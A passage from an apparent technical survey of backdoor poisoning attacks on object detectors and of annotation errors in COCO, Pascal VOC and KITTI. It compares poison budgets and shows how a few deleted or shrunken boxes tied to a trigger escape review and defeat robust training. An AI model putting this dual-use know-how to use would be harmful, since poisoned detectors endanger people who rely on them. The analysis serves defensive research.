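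Cheng and colleagues say edited annotations are easy to detect because a human inspector can see that the number of boxes doesn't match the number of objects. They didn't test this, and the evidence on missing boxes described earlier suggests that inspectors often overlook them. Their poisoned images each contain five opaque squares, which are probably easier to notice than a missing box around a pedestrian. If 5% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned image. The attack also worked with less conspicuous squares, with an ASR of 99.3% for a single square per image and 98.7% for half-transparent squares, but they poisoned every image in both tests.

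The hair dryer attack is harder to catch by random sampling because it affects only 190 images. A random sample of 200 COCO images would have only about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. But a reviewer who looked through the images class by class would find the attack immediately, since every hair dryer has a square on it.

The success rates of these attacks are hard to compare because the tests differed. Cheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both hid objects from YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 models trained on COCO. Zhao's rates were 95% to 99.7%, and Cheng's were 86% and 93.5%. But Cheng and colleagues put digital squares on objects of many classes in COCO's validation images, and counted only objects that the detector had found before. Zhao and colleagues filmed a few people with real umbrellas and counted video frames. *TransCAB* also counts frames, but from different videos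 and with a model trained on VOC. No study has run an image-only attack and an annotation-only attack on the same detector with the same test images.

The attacks also need different repairs. If a customer has a trusted team redraw every box, retraining will remove the umbrella backdoor but not Cheng's, because the boxes in Cheng's attack were already correct. Restoring the photographs from a trusted copy before retraining would instead remove Cheng's backdoor and leave the umbrella one, but this isn't possible for images that came from the attacker, since no clean original exists.

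## Should a poison budget be counted in images or in boxes?

A poison budget is the amount of training data that an attacker alters. Papers usually give it as a single percentage, which can mislead. Chan and colleagues poisoned 30% of COCO's images to make a detector misname objects, and Dunnett and colleagues poisoned 50% for their own attack, yet the 30% attack altered about three times as many boxes. Image counts and box counts measure different things, so a paper should report both, along with how many boxes the attacker could have altered.

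### Three rates and how to convert them

- Image poison rate = altered images / all images
- Box poison rate = altered boxes / all boxes
- Eligible-box poison rate = altered boxes / eligible boxes

"All" refers here to the clean dataset. A deleted box therefore stays in the denominator, and an inserted box counts as altered. The first two rates are related by the number of boxes per image:

box poison rate = image poison rate × (altered boxes per altered image) / (boxes per image)

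For COCO, *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 860,000 boxes in the 118,287 training images of the 2017 version, or 7.3 per image. *Microsoft COCO* reports 886,000 objects in the training and validation images of the first release, which is close enough for these conversions. If an attacker alters one box per image in half the images, the image poison rate is 50% and the box poison rate is 50% / 7.3, or about 7%.

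The conversion from images to boxes differs between datasets. One box per image is 14% of the boxes in COCO. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020), a study of accidental omissions, removed one box from every Pascal VOC image that had more than one, which eliminated 20.6% of the boxes.

### What published percentages amount to

Chan and colleagues count the poison budget in images and edit every qualifying box in each image they choose. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated one of Chan's attacks, they poisoned exactly one object per image. Poisoning 30% of the images therefore altered about 181,000 boxes in the original class-change attack and 35,000 in the re-test.

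The table converts several published rates. The COCO rows use the 2017 training set, and the rows for Chan's attacks assume that images are chosen at random. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports 257,253 person boxes in COCO, which is about 30% of COCO's boxes.

| Attack | Published rate | Altered boxes | Image rate | Box rate | Eligible-box rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, insertion | 10% of images | 11,800 | 10% | 1.4% | does not apply |
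| Chan, deletion of people | 20% of images | 51,000 | 20% | 6.0% | 20% |
| Chan, regional class change | 30% of images | 181,000 | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| Dunnett's re-test of the regional class change | 30% of images | 35,000 | 30% | 4.1% | not reported |
| Dunnett's own attack | 50% of images | 59,000 | 50% | 6.9% | not reported |
| Luo, zero-size boxes | 5% of objects | 43,000 | up to 31% | 5% | 5% |
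| Zhao, umbrellas | 1.5% of images | 3,645 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 100% |
| *ShrinkBox*, if 4% means eligible boxes | 4% | 592 | up to 9% | 1.7% | 4% |
| *ShrinkBox*, if 4% means all boxes | 4% | 1,418 | up to 21% | 4% | 9.6% |

Chan's 20% for deletion and Dunnett's 50% are similar numbers of boxes. The umbrella attack by Zhao and colleagues has by far the lowest box rate, although it altered every qualifying person-umbrella pair. Its 3,645 is a count of pairs, so the number of altered boxes would be slightly lower if some people qualified with two umbrellas. The attack's success rate leveled off once 0.9% of the images were poisoned. At two pairs per image, that is about 2,200 boxes, or 0.25% of COCO's total.

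*ShrinkBox* appears twice because its best-known figure, 4%, is ambiguous. The paper defines its poison ratios as shares of the 14,800 eligible boxes, which would make 4% about 592 boxes. But the abstract describes the 4% as a share of the "training instances". KITTI's training set has 35,450 of these, so 4% would be 2.4 times as many boxes. The second reading is more likely, because the paper's 10% ratio comes to 1,480 boxes, which is 4.2% of all 35,450.

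The 5% that Luo and colleagues report is also ambiguous. Their formula counts "samples", each of which they describe as the image of one object with one annotation, so the table lists the rate as a share of objects. If every COCO image had 7.3 boxes, altering a random 5% of boxes would affect 31% of the images. The real figure is lower because boxes are concentrated in crowded images. Dunnett and colleagues may give Luo's rate as 25% because 5% of the objects could well be spread over 25% of the images. Neither group gives this explanation, but if it is correct, the re-test poisoned far more objects than the original.

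### One benchmark, four meanings

Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that "poisoning rate" varies in meaning across the attacks they compare:

- For Chan's attack and their own, it is the share of images with one poisoned object.
- For Luo's attack, it is the share of eligible objects, so 100% means that every eligible object is poisoned.
- For the background triggers of Cheng and colleagues, it is a share of images, but each image gets several triggers.
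- For Morph, an attack by Doan and colleagues that pastes extra objects into a grid, it is the chance of adding a triggered object to an empty grid cell.

The actual poisoning rate can also fall below the stated rate. If an attacker wants to poison one object in 80% of the images but only 60% contain an eligible object, the actual rate cannot exceed 60%.

These differences make it hard to compare the attacks at a given percentage, but they don't undermine the main finding that Luo's attack was weaker at every rate. At 100%, Luo's attack alters every eligible object while Dunnett's alters only one per image, so Luo's attack poisoned at least as many objects and still did worse.

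### Replacing clean images or adding to them

A poisoned image can replace the clean original or sit alongside it in the dataset. Luo, Cheng and their colleagues replace the original. Zhao and colleagues edit annotations in place and add nothing. Chan and colleagues define the poisoned dataset as the full clean dataset plus the modified images, so each poisoned image also appears in its clean form.

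If an attacker adds poisoned copies of a fraction r of the images and keeps the originals, the poisoned share of the final dataset is r/(1 + r), which is less than the stated rate r. Chan's 20% becomes 16.7%, and a stated rate of 100% would leave half the images clean, whereas replacing the originals at that rate would leave none clean.

Adding poisoned copies alongside the original images may also make the trigger easier to learn, because the detector sees the same person once with a box and no trigger, and once with a trigger and no box, while the rest of the picture stays the same. None of these papers tests this. However, a search for near-duplicate images could find the pairs. COCO's creators ran a similar search to avoid splitting near-duplicates between parts of the dataset.

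Liu and colleagues used a 70% poisoning rate for disappearance, but their program poisons a new selection of images in each epoch, so the rate doesn't describe a fixed set. If the selections are independent, almost every image would appear in both clean and poisoned form over 20 epochs.

### What each rate is good for

The image poison rate is the right measure for planning a review because a reviewer's chance of opening a poisoned image depends on it. It doesn't measure how obvious the damage will be. One missing box in an image looks like an oversight, while ten look wrong at a glance.

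The box poison rate measures the attacker's labeling work. In one version of the umbrella attack, Zhao and colleagues altered both the person and the umbrella in each pair. This roughly doubled the number of edits, to as many as 7,290, but the image poison rate stayed at 1.5%.

The box rate also measures roughly how much of the training signal is false. The measure is rough because boxes differ in their effect on training. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label* (2025) removed 30% of the boxes from KAIST, a set of paired color and thermal street images. The detector's miss rate was 13.0% with random removal and 13.9% when narrow boxes were more likely to be removed. The difference was larger in daylight (14.0% against 15.5%) than at night (10.7% against 10.9%).

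The meaning of the eligible-box rate depends on where the trigger comes from. If the trigger is an object already in the photographs, such as an umbrella, the rate measures how consistently the trigger is paired with a false annotation. At 60%, four in ten people under umbrellas still have correct boxes, which weaken the backdoor.

If the attacker adds the trigger, every object with the trigger can have a poisoned box, whatever the poisoning rate. In *ShrinkBox*, every car with a Poké Ball has a shrunken box, whether the attacker poisons 1% or 50% of the eligible cars. The eligible-box rate then measures how many similar cars remain as normal examples. Once the rate passed 10% to 20%, AP for cars was higher on triggered images than on clean ones, and the gap was largest at 75%. *ShrinkBox* suggests that the models had started to favor the poisoned pattern because it was so common.

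Image-only attacks need a different count because they alter no boxes, so their box poison rate is zero by definition. In the hair dryer attack by Cheng and colleagues, it is more useful to report that 0.02% of all objects and 100% of the target class carried the trigger. Hair dryers are COCO's rarest class, with 198 boxes.

### The same 100 boxes, spread out or concentrated

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images with ten pedestrians in each, for a total of 10,000 boxes, and 100 of the pedestrians carry a yellow umbrella. An attacker deletes 100 boxes. The box poison rate is 1% whichever boxes the attacker chooses. The last column gives the best confidence for a pedestrian with a yellow umbrella, calculated as before with equal weights for positives and negatives.

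| Deleted boxes | Image rate | Box rate | Umbrella boxes deleted | Best confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pedestrian in each of 100 images | 10% | 1% | about 1% | 0.99 |
| All ten pedestrians in 10 random images | 1% | 1% | about 1% | 0.99 |
| All the umbrella carriers, who appear one per image | 10% | 1% | 100% | 0 |
| All the umbrella carriers, who appear ten per image | 1% | 1% | 100% | 0 |

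An attacker can therefore concentrate poison on a feature, which creates a backdoor, as in the earlier T-shirt example. The attacker can also concentrate it in a few images, but that doesn't change the result of this calculation, which treats every object separately.

Real training doesn't treat objects quite so separately. The second stage of Faster R-CNN, for example, reserves 16 places per image for regions that match an annotated box. Suppose every image has ten real boxes and each box matches the same number of regions. A single false box then gets 16/11, or about 1.5, of the 16 places. If the image has ten false boxes, each gets 16/20, or 0.8. Adding one false box to each of ten images, rather than all ten to one image, would therefore give each false box almost twice as much influence on this stage.

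Deleting every box in an image can cause a different problem. The study of omissions in VOC always left at least one box per image, on the grounds that images without any would make training unstable when the program processes only a few images at a time. Some training programs also skip images that have no boxes. If the program in the example did this, the second and fourth attacks would have no effect.

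### Which works better?

Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, though with background triggers rather than boxes. They varied the number of noise squares per image and the share of images poisoned separately. Placing one square in every image gave an ASR of 99.3%, while placing five squares in 20% of the images gave 91.9%, with about 118,000 squares in total in both cases. The ASR barely changed between poison rates of 5% and 50%, so a gap of 7 points is probably not chance. But the gap may have arisen because poisoning every image left no unpoisoned images in the dataset.

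The results of *Event Burst Trigger*, described earlier, are mixed. Putting the false boxes into half as many samples produced more candidates in one comparison and fewer in the other.

Comparing Chan's class-change attack with Dunnett's re-test gives little evidence about spreading, because the two ASRs cover different objects. Dunnett and colleagues tested only objects large enough to carry their trigger, while Chan's ASR includes the small objects that detectors often miss. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, the re-test altered about a fifth as many boxes and had a much higher ASR, which would seem to favor spreading if the two ASRs were comparable.

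*BadFusion* (2024) provides better evidence that the consistency of poisoned samples can matter more than their quantity. It attacks detectors that combine camera images with lidar. Only some of the trigger's pixels take effect, and their number varies from sample to sample. With a 15-by-15-pixel trigger, poisoning 15% of the data worked better than poisoning 20%. The higher rate added 800 poisoned samples, of which 342 had a number of effective pixels in the consistent range and 458 did not. With a 20-by-20-pixel trigger, 443 of the added samples were consistent and 357 were not, and the higher rate worked better. *BadFusion* gives this difference in consistency as the likely explanation but does not test it separately.

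None of these studies held the number of altered boxes fixed and varied only how many images contained them. In a simple experiment, researchers could put a trigger on 10,000 people in COCO and delete their boxes, once with one person per image in 10,000 images and once with five per image in 2,000. They would then train a detector on each version and test both on the same images.

### What a paper should report

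Raw counts are more useful than percentages, because readers can compute any rate from them. At a minimum, a paper should give:

- the number of images and boxes in the clean training set
- the number of images and boxes altered, with the average and maximum number of altered boxes per image
- the rule that makes a box eligible, and the number of eligible boxes
- the number of objects with the trigger that keep a correct annotation
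- whether poisoned images replace clean ones or are additions, and whether the selection changes during training

For video, a paper should also report whether the altered frames are consecutive. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020), a study of accidental errors, treats the two cases separately, removing the boxes either from a run of consecutive frames in every 100 or from the same share of frames chosen independently.

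Zhao and colleagues nearly meet this standard. They give the number of images, the number of pairs and the exact rule for choosing them, but not the number of umbrella scenes that kept their correct boxes in the runs with fewer poisoned images. This omission makes the 0.9% threshold hard to interpret.

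## How much do random annotation errors hurt a detector?

At low rates, random errors do little damage on a large dataset. Faster R-CNN lost 2.4 points of mAP when a fifth of COCO's training boxes had the wrong class, and 1.3 points when a fifth were missing. The losses are larger when several kinds of error occur together, when objects are small and when the dataset is small.

### Four kinds of error at equal rates

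In the most direct comparison, *Universal Noise Annotation*, Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with four kinds of random error: wrong classes, misplaced boxes, missing boxes, and false boxes with a random class and position. They also trained it with all four at once, each at the stated rate. Without added errors, mAP was 37.4%, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

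| Error | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 36.5% | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| Misplaced box | 37.0% | 36.6% | 35.7% | 35.4% |
| Missing box | 37.1% | 36.8% | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| False box | 37.1% | 36.9% | 36.6% | 36.5% |
| All four | 35.7% | 33.1% | 29.9% | 26.6% |

A fifth of COCO's boxes is about 172,000, so for every 10,000 boxes altered, the detector lost about 0.14 points from wrong classes, 0.12 from misplaced boxes, 0.08 from missing boxes and 0.05 from false boxes. The last figure assumes that the rate for false boxes is also a share of the real ones.

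Wrong classes probably do the most damage because each one combines two errors. If a cyclist's box is labeled "car", the detector loses an example of a cyclist and gains a false example of a car. At 20%, missing and false boxes together lower the score by 2.2 points and wrong classes lower it by 2.4, which is consistent with this explanation.

At a 20% error rate, the four errors together lower mAP by 10.8 points, well above the 6.6-point sum of their separate losses. If the errors occur independently, only 51% of the original boxes (0.8 cubed) keep their correct class and position. At a 40% error rate, only 22% do, and mAP drops to 1.0%.

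### Why other studies report different losses

An early paper, *Missing Labels in Object Detection* (Xu, Bai and Ghanem, 2019), concluded that detectors depend heavily on the quality of their annotations. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) reports that when Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the boxes, mAP on VOC 2007 fell from about 70% to 65%. That is almost four times the loss that Ryoo and colleagues measured on COCO, a much larger dataset.

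In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) trained SSD, a one-stage detector, on KITTI. Its AP for cars was 62.9% without added annotation errors.

| Error | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes for every object in an image | 50.6% | 38.5% |
| Misplaced and resized boxes | 57.7% | 50.2% |
| Missing boxes | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| One false box added to an image | 56.0% | 58.7% |

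The rates in the last row are shares of images. KITTI has about five boxes per image, so adding a false box to a quarter of the images creates only about 5% more boxes. Per box, false boxes were the most harmful error at that rate, which contradicts the COCO results. But doubling their number reduced the loss, so chance probably had a large effect on these two figures.

In *Every human makes mistakes*, Michielsen (2024) tested a newer detector, YOLOv8, pretrained on COCO and then trained on VOC 2012. Removing 30% of the boxes lowered mAP from 54.1% to 51.9%, and removing 50% lowered it to 46.2%. Adding false boxes had almost no effect at any rate up to 50%. Wrong classes at a rate of 50% reduced mAP by 12% in relative terms, slightly less than missing boxes at the same rate, so the ranking of error types by harm can change when errors are very common.

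With 10% false boxes, Faster R-CNN lost 18% of its score in Michielsen's tests but about 1% in tests by Ryoo and colleagues. The second result, measured on COCO, is more reliable. Michielsen trained the detector for at most 10 epochs on a smaller dataset and ran each test once, and the score rose and fell irregularly as the number of false boxes increased.

Object size and dataset size may also matter. VisDrone, a set of aerial images, has about 54 boxes per image, compared with 2.3 in VOC. Removing half of the boxes lowered YOLOv8's score by 29% on VisDrone and 15% on VOC. Michielsen attributes this to VisDrone's many small objects, but its images are also far more crowded, and the test can't separate the two effects. On a set of only 1,116 brain scans, giving half of the boxes the wrong class lowered the score by 38%, three times the drop on VOC.

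The measured harm from misplaced boxes depends heavily on the IoU threshold. With 40% of the boxes misplaced, YOLOv8 lost about 10% of its mAP averaged over ten thresholds. With half misplaced, mAP at the strictest threshold, 0.95, fell from 14% to 2.5%.

These studies suggest that wrong classes usually do the most damage per box, followed by misplaced boxes and then missing ones. False boxes usually do the least, but their effect varies most between studies. Misplaced boxes can do the most damage when objects are small or the IoU threshold is strict.

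### Confidence scores can change while mAP does not

Random omissions should lower confidence scores without changing their order, according to the earlier calculation. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) reports this pattern for Faster R-CNN on VOC. Removing 30% of the boxes in each class made little difference to mAP at an IoU of 0.5, but the difference grew as the researchers raised the confidence cutoff. They advise users to choose a new cutoff for each class.

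*Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* measures the change in confidence more precisely. The researchers trained YOLOv3 on thermal video of drones and measured its hit rate (the share of drones it found) and its false alarms. They then adjusted each model's cutoff to give the original 2.4 false alarms per minute.

| Error added | Hit rate, cutoff 0.5 | False alarms per minute, cutoff 0.5 | Adjusted cutoff | Hit rate, adjusted cutoff |
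|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 2.4 | 0.50 | 97.5% |
| Boxes missing from a random 25% of frames | 94.1% | 0.3 | 0.40 | 97.2% |
| Boxes missing from 25% of frames, in unbroken runs | 83.2% | 1.0 | 0.38 | 90.8% |
| False boxes in a random 25% of frames | 97.8% | 9.7 | 0.72 | 94.1% |
| All boxes shifted, typically by 10% of their size | 29.9% | 1.1 | 0.30 | 87.8% |

With 25% of the boxes missing at random, the calculation with equal weights gives an adjusted cutoff of 0.375, close to the measured 0.40. The calculation doesn't predict the result for false boxes, which should have little effect on confidence if they are scattered at random. The researchers suggest that the false boxes raised the detector's scores in general.

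Removing the boxes from long runs of consecutive frames reduced the adjusted hit rate by 6.7 points, compared with 0.3 points when the same share of frames was chosen at random. A drone looks similar in neighboring frames, so a long gap removes every example of certain poses and teaches the detector to treat them as background. An accidental gap of this kind therefore resembles deliberately deleting the boxes of objects that share a visible feature.

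### Do newer detectors cope better?

Ryoo and colleagues also trained several detectors, including OHEM and ATSS, on COCO with all four kinds of error at once. OHEM is Faster R-CNN with extra training on the examples it gets most wrong, and ATSS is the method Zhang and colleagues developed from their comparison of RetinaNet and FCOS.

| Detector | mAP, no added errors | mAP, 20% of each error | Share of mAP kept at 20% | mAP, 40% of each error |
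|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4% | 26.6% | 71% | 1.0% |
| OHEM | 37.7% | 25.3% | 67% | 0.3% |
| RetinaNet | 36.5% | 27.6% | 76% | 1.8% |
| FCOS | 36.5% | 29.7% | 81% | 9.0% |
| ATSS | 39.4% | 32.4% | 82% | 11.8% |
| DINO | 49.0% | 36.5% | 74% | 15.5% |

Ryoo and colleagues conclude that detectors have become more robust as they have improved. DINO, the transformer, had the highest mAP at every error rate. But at 20% it lost 12.5 points, compared with 6.8 for FCOS, so part of its lead comes from starting with a higher mAP. It kept a larger share of its original mAP than the other detectors only at 40%.

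OHEM was slightly better than plain Faster R-CNN on clean annotations but worse at every error rate in the table, which supports the earlier warning about hard examples.

The damage also depends on the part of the network that extracts visual features. When Ryoo and colleagues replaced Faster R-CNN's standard feature extractor with the newer ConvNeXt, clean mAP rose to 43.0%, and the drop in mAP at 20% shrank from 10.8 to 8.2 points.

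### How errors in the test set distort the score

The controlled experiments add errors only to the training annotations, but the test annotations also contain errors. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector finds 90 of them with no false reports, for an AP of 0.90. If the test set is missing boxes for 20 of the pedestrians, chosen at random, about 18 correct detections count as false. The same detector still has a recall of 0.90, but its precision falls to 0.80 and its AP to about 0.72.

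Correcting a test set can also lower scores, because the new boxes often belong to objects that are hard to find. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* compares the mAP of the same detectors on original and corrected test boxes:

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, corrected | KITTI, original | KITTI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9% | 52.1% | 29.2% | 39.4% |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4% | 47.2% | 78.5% | 27.3% |
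| YOLOv8-L | 51.7% | 47.8% | 74.7% | 26.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1% | 43.1% | 65.3% | 26.7% |

On KITTI, three of the four detectors had learned from the original annotations, including their omissions. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, had not trained on KITTI's boxes, and some of its apparent false detections were real objects. The researchers describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from last of the four to first.

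A test set with the same errors as the training set can hide those errors. Chadwick and Newman trained SSD on boxes that another detector had drawn, and its AP was 52.8% on test boxes produced in the same way but 30.2% on a hand-labeled subset. The choice of frames may explain part of this gap.

Annotation errors also make small differences between detectors hard to interpret. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers altered the validation boxes of Argoverse 2, a driving dataset, to match the errors they had measured in a sample. This changed one detector's scores by more than the margin by which it had led the benchmark.

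Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst tried to estimate the highest score that inconsistent test annotations allow on LVIS, a dataset with over 1,200 classes. They took 5,000 images that two people had annotated independently and scored one person's boxes against the other's. The resulting mAP was between 62.6% and 67.5%. A leading detector, Co-DETR, scored 66.8%, so they concluded that label quality now limits performance on LVIS more than the models do.

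This limit isn't strict, because people's boxes have no confidence scores. Suppose two people each mark 100 objects and agree on 80. Scoring one person's boxes against the other's gives a precision and recall of 0.8 and an AP of about 0.64. A detector that reports all 120 objects that either person marked, and ranks the 80 agreed ones first, would have an AP of about 0.98 against either person.

### Training methods for noisy boxes

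Some training methods reduce the harm from bad annotations. Chadwick and Newman adapted co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects only low-loss examples for the other. Wrong annotations tend to produce a high loss early in training because networks usually learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions.

Ranking every example by its loss fails in detection because both networks can learn to predict only background and treat every real object as an annotation error. Chadwick and Newman avoided this by separately ranking the class loss of positives, the loss of hard negatives and the position loss of positives. With missing, false and misplaced boxes, each at a rate of 50%, this raised AP for cars from 31.7% to 60.5%.

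*Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applies a similar method to YOLOv5 on KITTI, using training boxes drawn by vision-language models. The method raised mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 31.1% to 46.6%. Adding human annotations for a tenth of the data raised it to 58.0%.

In teacher-student training, one copy of the detector (the teacher) predicts boxes that the annotators may have missed, and another (the student) learns from them. Ryoo and colleagues tested one such method, SoftTeacher, on Faster R-CNN with all four types of error. It raised mAP by 0.3 points at a 5% error rate and by 2.4 points at 20%. They also tested OA-MIL, which corrects misplaced boxes during training, but it lowered mAP by 1.0 to 1.9 points, probably because it relies on class information to move the boxes and many of the class labels were wrong.

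A third approach, from *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020), treats regions without a box as unlabeled rather than as background, since some may contain objects. The loss first counts all of these regions as background, then subtracts the expected contribution of the unannotated objects, which it estimates from the annotated ones. The researchers report improvements across a wide range of missing-box rates. Even with no boxes removed, mAP rose by 0.2 points on VOC and 0.3 on COCO, possibly because both datasets already lack some boxes.

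### Would these methods stop a backdoor?

Chadwick and Newman tested their training method on simulated errors and automatic labels, and Ryoo and colleagues tested theirs on random errors. Neither group tested deliberate poisoning, so their gains don't show whether either method would remove a backdoor.

The methods rely on correct annotations outnumbering wrong ones. Chadwick and Newman state that co-teaching needs fewer than half of the labels to be wrong, so that the errors don't form a stronger pattern than the correct labels. The earlier T-shirt example easily meets this condition, since only 2% of all pedestrian boxes are missing. But every box is missing for people in the T-shirt, so the detector has no correct examples of them to learn from.

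Co-teaching might still help at the start of training. A network that has learned to recognize people but not the T-shirt would detect the wearer as a person. The missing box would then cause a high loss, and the other network wouldn't train on that region.

Once a network has learned the backdoor, its loss on poisoned examples is low, so the filter keeps them. In Chadwick and Newman's KITTI experiments, the filter reached full strength only after 50 epochs. YOLOv3 learned to link Cheng's noise square with background within one epoch on COCO, although deleted boxes may take longer to learn. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, found that wrong labels do particular harm when an image classifier learns them early.

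A poisoned teacher would probably preserve the backdoor too. *MonoSAOD* (2026) notes that methods for filling in missing boxes mostly select them by the model's confidence. A teacher with the T-shirt backdoor gives the wearer a low score, so it doesn't restore the missing box. If the attacker instead inserted false boxes around a pattern, the teacher detects that pattern with high confidence and may add more false boxes wherever it appears.

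Treating regions without boxes as unlabeled has a similar weakness. This method estimates the unannotated objects from the annotated people, none of whom wears the T-shirt, so the best confidence for someone wearing it is still 0.

A model trained on other, trusted data would have a better chance, because it wouldn't have learned this backdoor. *FMG-Det* (2025) uses large pretrained models to correct boxes before training, which might enlarge the boxes that *ShrinkBox* shrinks. *FMG-Det* concerns ordinary inaccuracies, so its use against *ShrinkBox* is untested.

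### Random sabotage and targeted poisoning

Experiments with random errors give a rough limit on what an attacker can achieve by corrupting boxes without choosing them carefully. If mAP falls in proportion to the number of errors at low error rates, giving 1% of COCO's boxes (8,600) the wrong class would lower Faster R-CNN's mAP by about 0.2 points. The limit is looser for small datasets and for datasets full of small objects.

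The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses which boxes to change, even without a trigger. Deleting COCO's few hair dryer boxes, for example, would leave a detector trained from scratch unable to find hair dryers, but its mAP would hardly change.

Random errors also tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker can make every error in the same direction. If annotators misplace a car's edges equally often in each direction, the detector can still learn roughly where the edges are. The errors in *ShrinkBox* don't cancel out, because all the altered boxes are too small.

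Results on random errors are least useful for predicting the effect of a backdoor attack. At the rate Ryoo and colleagues measured, giving a random 0.4% of COCO's boxes a wrong class would lower Faster R-CNN's mAP by less than 0.1 points. The umbrella attack by Zhao and colleagues altered about the same share of boxes, all on people under umbrellas, and planted a backdoor that almost always worked in their tests.

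## How many annotation errors do COCO, Pascal VOC and driving datasets already contain?

Missing boxes are by far the most common annotation error in the best-known detection datasets. Experts who counted every visible object found that 13% of the objects in COCO and 19% of those in Pascal VOC had no box. Wrong class names are much rarer, at 3% or less. Many boxes are missing because of a dataset's labeling rules, so the error rate depends heavily on what an auditor counts as an error. An attacker can easily hide deleted boxes in the overall error rate, but not in the rate for the objects the attack targets.

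### Error rates by type

The broadest audit, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (September 2026), covers COCO's 5,000 validation images, Pascal VOC 2012, KITTI, and Cityscapes, a dataset of city street scenes. Three crowd workers in turn marked every object of a given class, including doubtful ones, with a point. Other workers drew a tight box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then chose its class. For the Cityscapes training images, workers only added objects that the original annotators had missed.

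The researchers then compared the new boxes with the original ones. An object counted as missing if no original box had an IoU above 0.1 with its new box, and as misplaced if the best IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5. To find wrong classes, an expert checked 200 random original boxes per dataset and counted only errors that were certain. To find false boxes, the researchers checked every original box without a counterpart in the new set and rejected those that didn't belong in the dataset. Some rejected boxes surrounded a real object or group too loosely.

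| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class | False or too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1% (7.3%) | 21.0% (9.5%) | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% (2.4%) | 7.0% (4.1%) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| KITTI | 57.4% (2.4%) | 18.1% (5.5%) | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% (3.6%) | 3.8% (2.1%) | 1.5% | 2.1% (validation images only) |

The percentages are shares of the original boxes, except those for wrong classes, which are shares of the 200 sampled boxes. The percentages in parentheses count only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class had a probability of at least 80% based on the workers' votes.

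The figures for wrong classes are rough. COCO's 3.0% is based on six boxes out of 200, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. Comparing the old and new annotations directly gave only 0.7%, but this ignored pairs of boxes with an IoU of 0.7 or less.

Three experts separately searched 600 random images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) for objects without a box. The original annotations lacked 13.1% of the visible objects in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC, 11.1% in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI. COCO's 13.1% is far below the 44.1% in the table, partly because the 13.1% is a share of all visible objects and the 44.1% is a share of the original boxes. The 16,219 missing boxes are 31% of the original and missing boxes together. Much of the remaining gap may come from dense groups, such as piles of carrots, in which the experts probably didn't count every object. They counted 7.8 objects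 per COCO image, while the new annotations contain 10.3.

Even the new annotations lacked 6% of the objects in COCO, 9% in Pascal VOC and 12% in KITTI, by the experts' count.

### Four counts of the same photographs

*Microsoft COCO*, the paper that introduced the dataset, gives a much more favorable estimate, reporting that eight workers together found over 99% of the object categories present in the images. This figure counts categories rather than boxes, so workers who mark only one of twelve apples in a photograph have still found the category "apple".

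Once COCO's workers had outlined 10 to 15 objects of one category in an image, they marked the rest as a single "crowd" region, which scoring ignores. A spectator inside such a region has no box of their own, but this is not an annotation error.

Other teams have re-annotated COCO under different rules. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes COCO-ReM, whose creators imported objects from LVIS, which covers the same photographs more exhaustively, added some that detectors had found, and checked the validation set by hand. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) describes Sama-COCO, for which up to 500 annotators at the labeling company Sama revised the existing annotations. They were told to split crowds into individuals where possible and to ignore anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. *Combating noisy labels in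 object detection datasets* (Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) gives the resulting number of boxes.

| Annotations of COCO's 5,000 validation images | Boxes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36,781 | |
| COCO-ReM | 40,689 | +11% |
| Sama-COCO | 47,469 | +29% |
| *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* | 51,487 | +40% |

The counts differ largely because the teams treated small and tightly packed objects differently. In the 2026 audit, the count of carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and that of books from 1,161 to 3,218, while that of dogs fell from 218 to 208. Chachuła and colleagues note that many of the boxes Sama added are very small, and that whether to draw them is a policy choice. Some of Sama's annotators also took the instruction to ignore tiny objects to mean they should delete existing boxes, while others left those boxes in place.

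Zimmermann and colleagues call Sama-COCO neither better nor worse than the original COCO annotations. They scored each set of boxes against the other and got an mAP of 62% to 64% at an IoU of 0.5. For two sets of human-drawn boxes, AP is roughly precision times recall, so if precision and recall are equal, about 79% of the boxes in each set have a match in the other. Averaged over ten IoU thresholds, mAP was only 33% to 36% for small objects, compared with 64% to 65% for large ones.

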